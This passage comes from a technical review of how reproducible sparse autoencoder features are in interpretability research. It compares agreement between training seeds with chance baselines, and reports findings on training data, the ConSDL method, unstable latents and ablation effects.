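Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction. But an average cosine is hard to interpret without the value expected by chance. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physical equations, reports a mean similarity of about 0.35 between seeds. By chance, the closest match typically reaches 0.34 in the 100-dimensional synthetic test but only 0.09 in the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries. A mean of 0.35 could therefore indicate no agreement beyond chance or a good deal of it, depending on the dictionaries compared.

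*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a 2026 study, compares every agreement score with the score random dictionaries would get on the same measure. When SAEs were trained briefly on a reused set of stored activations, their reconstruction error seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between their decoders was still within 1.5 per cent of the chance value. Longer training made the decoder directions more similar, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do in the model improved more slowly.

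The synthetic test showed that even random directions can reconstruct fairly well, so two SAEs can have good reconstructions while their decoders are still close to different random starts. In that case, the two SAEs will agree only by chance.

Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tracked the same gap over much longer training. On a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data). The average cosine between each latent and its closest counterpart in another run kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the chance value of about 0.30. On a layer of Pythia-410M, the average cosine ended at 4.3 to 4.7 times chance for SAEs of very different widths.

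Resampling dead latents can also raise agreement between runs temporarily. When Liu resampled them, the average cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resampling. Resampling typically points dead latents at badly reconstructed activations, so two runs that reconstructed the same activations badly would have received nearly the same new directions. The brief agreement would then come from the resampling rather than from what the runs had learned. A high agreement score just after resampling is therefore poor evidence of recurring features.

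### More data and better codes

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested how much training data SAEs need for their latents to agree in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and matched each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" is the share of latents that match the same reference latent by encoder and by decoder, and "shared" is the share for which both cosines also exceed 0.7.

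| Training activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference after training on 25 to 50 million activations, and often after 5 million. Scores on the one-latent probe also changed little, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes did better than the reference. So an SAE can score about as well as the reference on these tests while sharing very few latents with it. An analyst who wants to study a particular latent has more reason to train on a lot of data than one who only wants good reconstruction.

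The "same partner" column probably overstates what the SAEs learned in common. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same number in both SAEs, such as latent 2782 matched with latent 2782. With many thousands of latents, this would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, latents whose weights barely changed would match because of that shared start. The two latents numbered 2782 have a similarity below 0.2 and quite different descriptions, one about the word "average" and the other about mathematical formatting.

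A threshold of 0.7 can also reject latents that match the same feature. Suppose two latents each have a cosine of $c$ with the same true feature, and their errors are unrelated. Their cosine with each other is $c^2$, so each needs a cosine of about 0.84 with the feature for the pair to reach 0.7. If each had a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, about the most a soft-frozen decoder column can typically reach, their cosine with each other would be only 0.36 and they wouldn't count as shared.

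Ghosh and colleagues also prove when more data should make two SAEs agree completely. The SAEs must have the same objective, the data must be representative, training must reach the best solution, and every best solution must contain the same features apart from their order. More data mainly helps make the data representative. If several different dictionaries fit equally well, or if training doesn't reach the best solution, two SAEs can disagree however much data they are trained on.

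Choi and colleagues instead developed a training method, ConSDL, that has no encoder. For each activation, it solves an optimisation problem to find a sparse code using the current dictionary, adjusts the strengths of the chosen elements to undo the shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty, and then updates the dictionary. It also penalises pairs of very similar elements that are active together. On four sets of activations from vision and language models, agreement between ConSDL dictionaries from different seeds was 17.6 per cent higher than the average for six SAE designs, and agreement between codes was 35.9 per cent higher.

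On synthetic data, ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those with large dictionaries and rare features. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the true features, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. This is the best evidence so far that agreement is worth measuring on real models, where nobody can check recovery. But the synthetic activations were sparse sums of fixed directions, so there was a true set of features for the runs to agree on.

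When there is no such answer, or when a wrong one gives a lower loss, runs can agree on something else. When L0 is too low, for example, merging features that tend to occur together reduces the loss in every run. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that the objective itself can cause merging and splitting, even without problems with the encoder, the optimisation or limited data. A more consistent method could therefore find the same mixtures more reliably. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time, but nobody takes this as proof that they are the model's features.

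### Real features that don't recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most latents recurred in either nearly all of them or almost none. The average is higher than in the Pythia and Llama experiments, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

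The unstable latents, which almost never recurred, mattered less individually. They fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, so that the unstable group fired more in total. Removing the unstable group still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable group did.

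Nevertheless, the unstable latents had some structure. A classifier trained to recognise their decoder directions in one SAE did almost as well on another, which suggests that different runs place these latents in the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that runs often find the same subspace but divide it up differently.

For example, suppose some property of the text varies evenly in all directions within a 20-dimensional subspace, and each SAE covers that subspace with 100 latents. Any set of 100 directions would work equally well if it were rotated within the subspace. A latent's closest match in another run would typically have a cosine of about 0.6, so few latents would pass the 0.7 threshold, even though both SAEs cover the same subspace and the model might use it constantly.

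The overlap between subspaces should also be compared with chance. The unstable latents of Gerasimov and colleagues have an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap heavily, because a random direction has on average 60 per cent of its squared length in each. The classifier is stronger evidence than the overlap because it has to distinguish unstable directions from the other latents in the same space.

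A latent can therefore fail to recur across seeds because it tracks a rare feature that most runs miss, because it lies in a subspace with no preferred directions, or because it fitted a quirk of one run. Training with more seeds alone doesn't distinguish these causes. Comparing the subspaces across runs helps identify a subspace with no preferred directions, and checking whether the latent predicts anything on new text helps identify a quirk of one run.

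### Recurring latents that the model may not use

Latents with matching decoder directions may also do different things, since they may fire on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effects of latents directly in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution at a middle or late layer, separately removed that of its match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the distance between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

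Between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the width. At the edited layer itself, the corresponding error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the two latents' values across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of the sizes of those values. Even with the best $r$, this error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so it falls to a quarter only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51 even if they always fire together. Many latents that count as shared under the usual rule would therefore fail this test. The error at the edited layer predicted the result at the output for all but about 1 per cent of pairs.

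No pair passed when the second SAE had a random decoder. This was almost guaranteed, because the closest of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent's direction. A more useful control kept each decoder direction but paired it with another latent's encoder. None of those pairs passed either, even though their directions still matched perfectly.

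Passing this test shows that two latents have the same effect when removed, but not that the effect is important. Li included any latent whose removal changed the output by at least a hundred-millionth of the output's squared size. To claim that a model uses a latent, we also need to know how large an effect removing an arbitrary latent would have.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* makes this comparison in a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings that option prices suggest. The network was trained on 45 trading sessions of quotes for options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Such a network is convenient because traders already have precise descriptors for what it might represent, such as moneyness (how far an option's agreed price is from the current market price) and skew (how implied volatility differs between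 options with high and low agreed prices).

In the standard analysis, five families of latents recurred across seeds: moneyness, earlier skew, earlier curvature, the price level and interest rates. Linear probes on the SAE's code also predicted four descriptors other than moneyness, explaining 27 to 49 per cent of their variance on new data. By the usual standards, the SAE had recovered several concepts.

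The researchers then replaced the value of one latent at a time and measured how much the forecast changed. As a baseline, they did the same with other latents picked at random from the same SAE. The moneyness latents had an average effect 4.49 times the baseline ($p < 0.001$), while the effects of the other families were no larger than the baseline. Without this comparison, any nonzero change in the forecast could have been mistaken for evidence that the network uses the concept.

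An effect no larger than the random baseline doesn't prove that the network ignores a concept. The randomly chosen latents are also trained and may matter themselves, so the comparison shows only that the tested latents matter no more than typical ones. A concept spread over many latents could also have a large effect through all of them together, even if each one has only a small effect. Changing moneyness and skew latents together produced a larger interaction than expected from 300 random pairs ($p = 0.030$), so skew may matter in combination with moneyness. That result is much weaker than the one for moneyness alone, and if the researchers tested all ten pairs of the five families, one such result could easily be due to chance.
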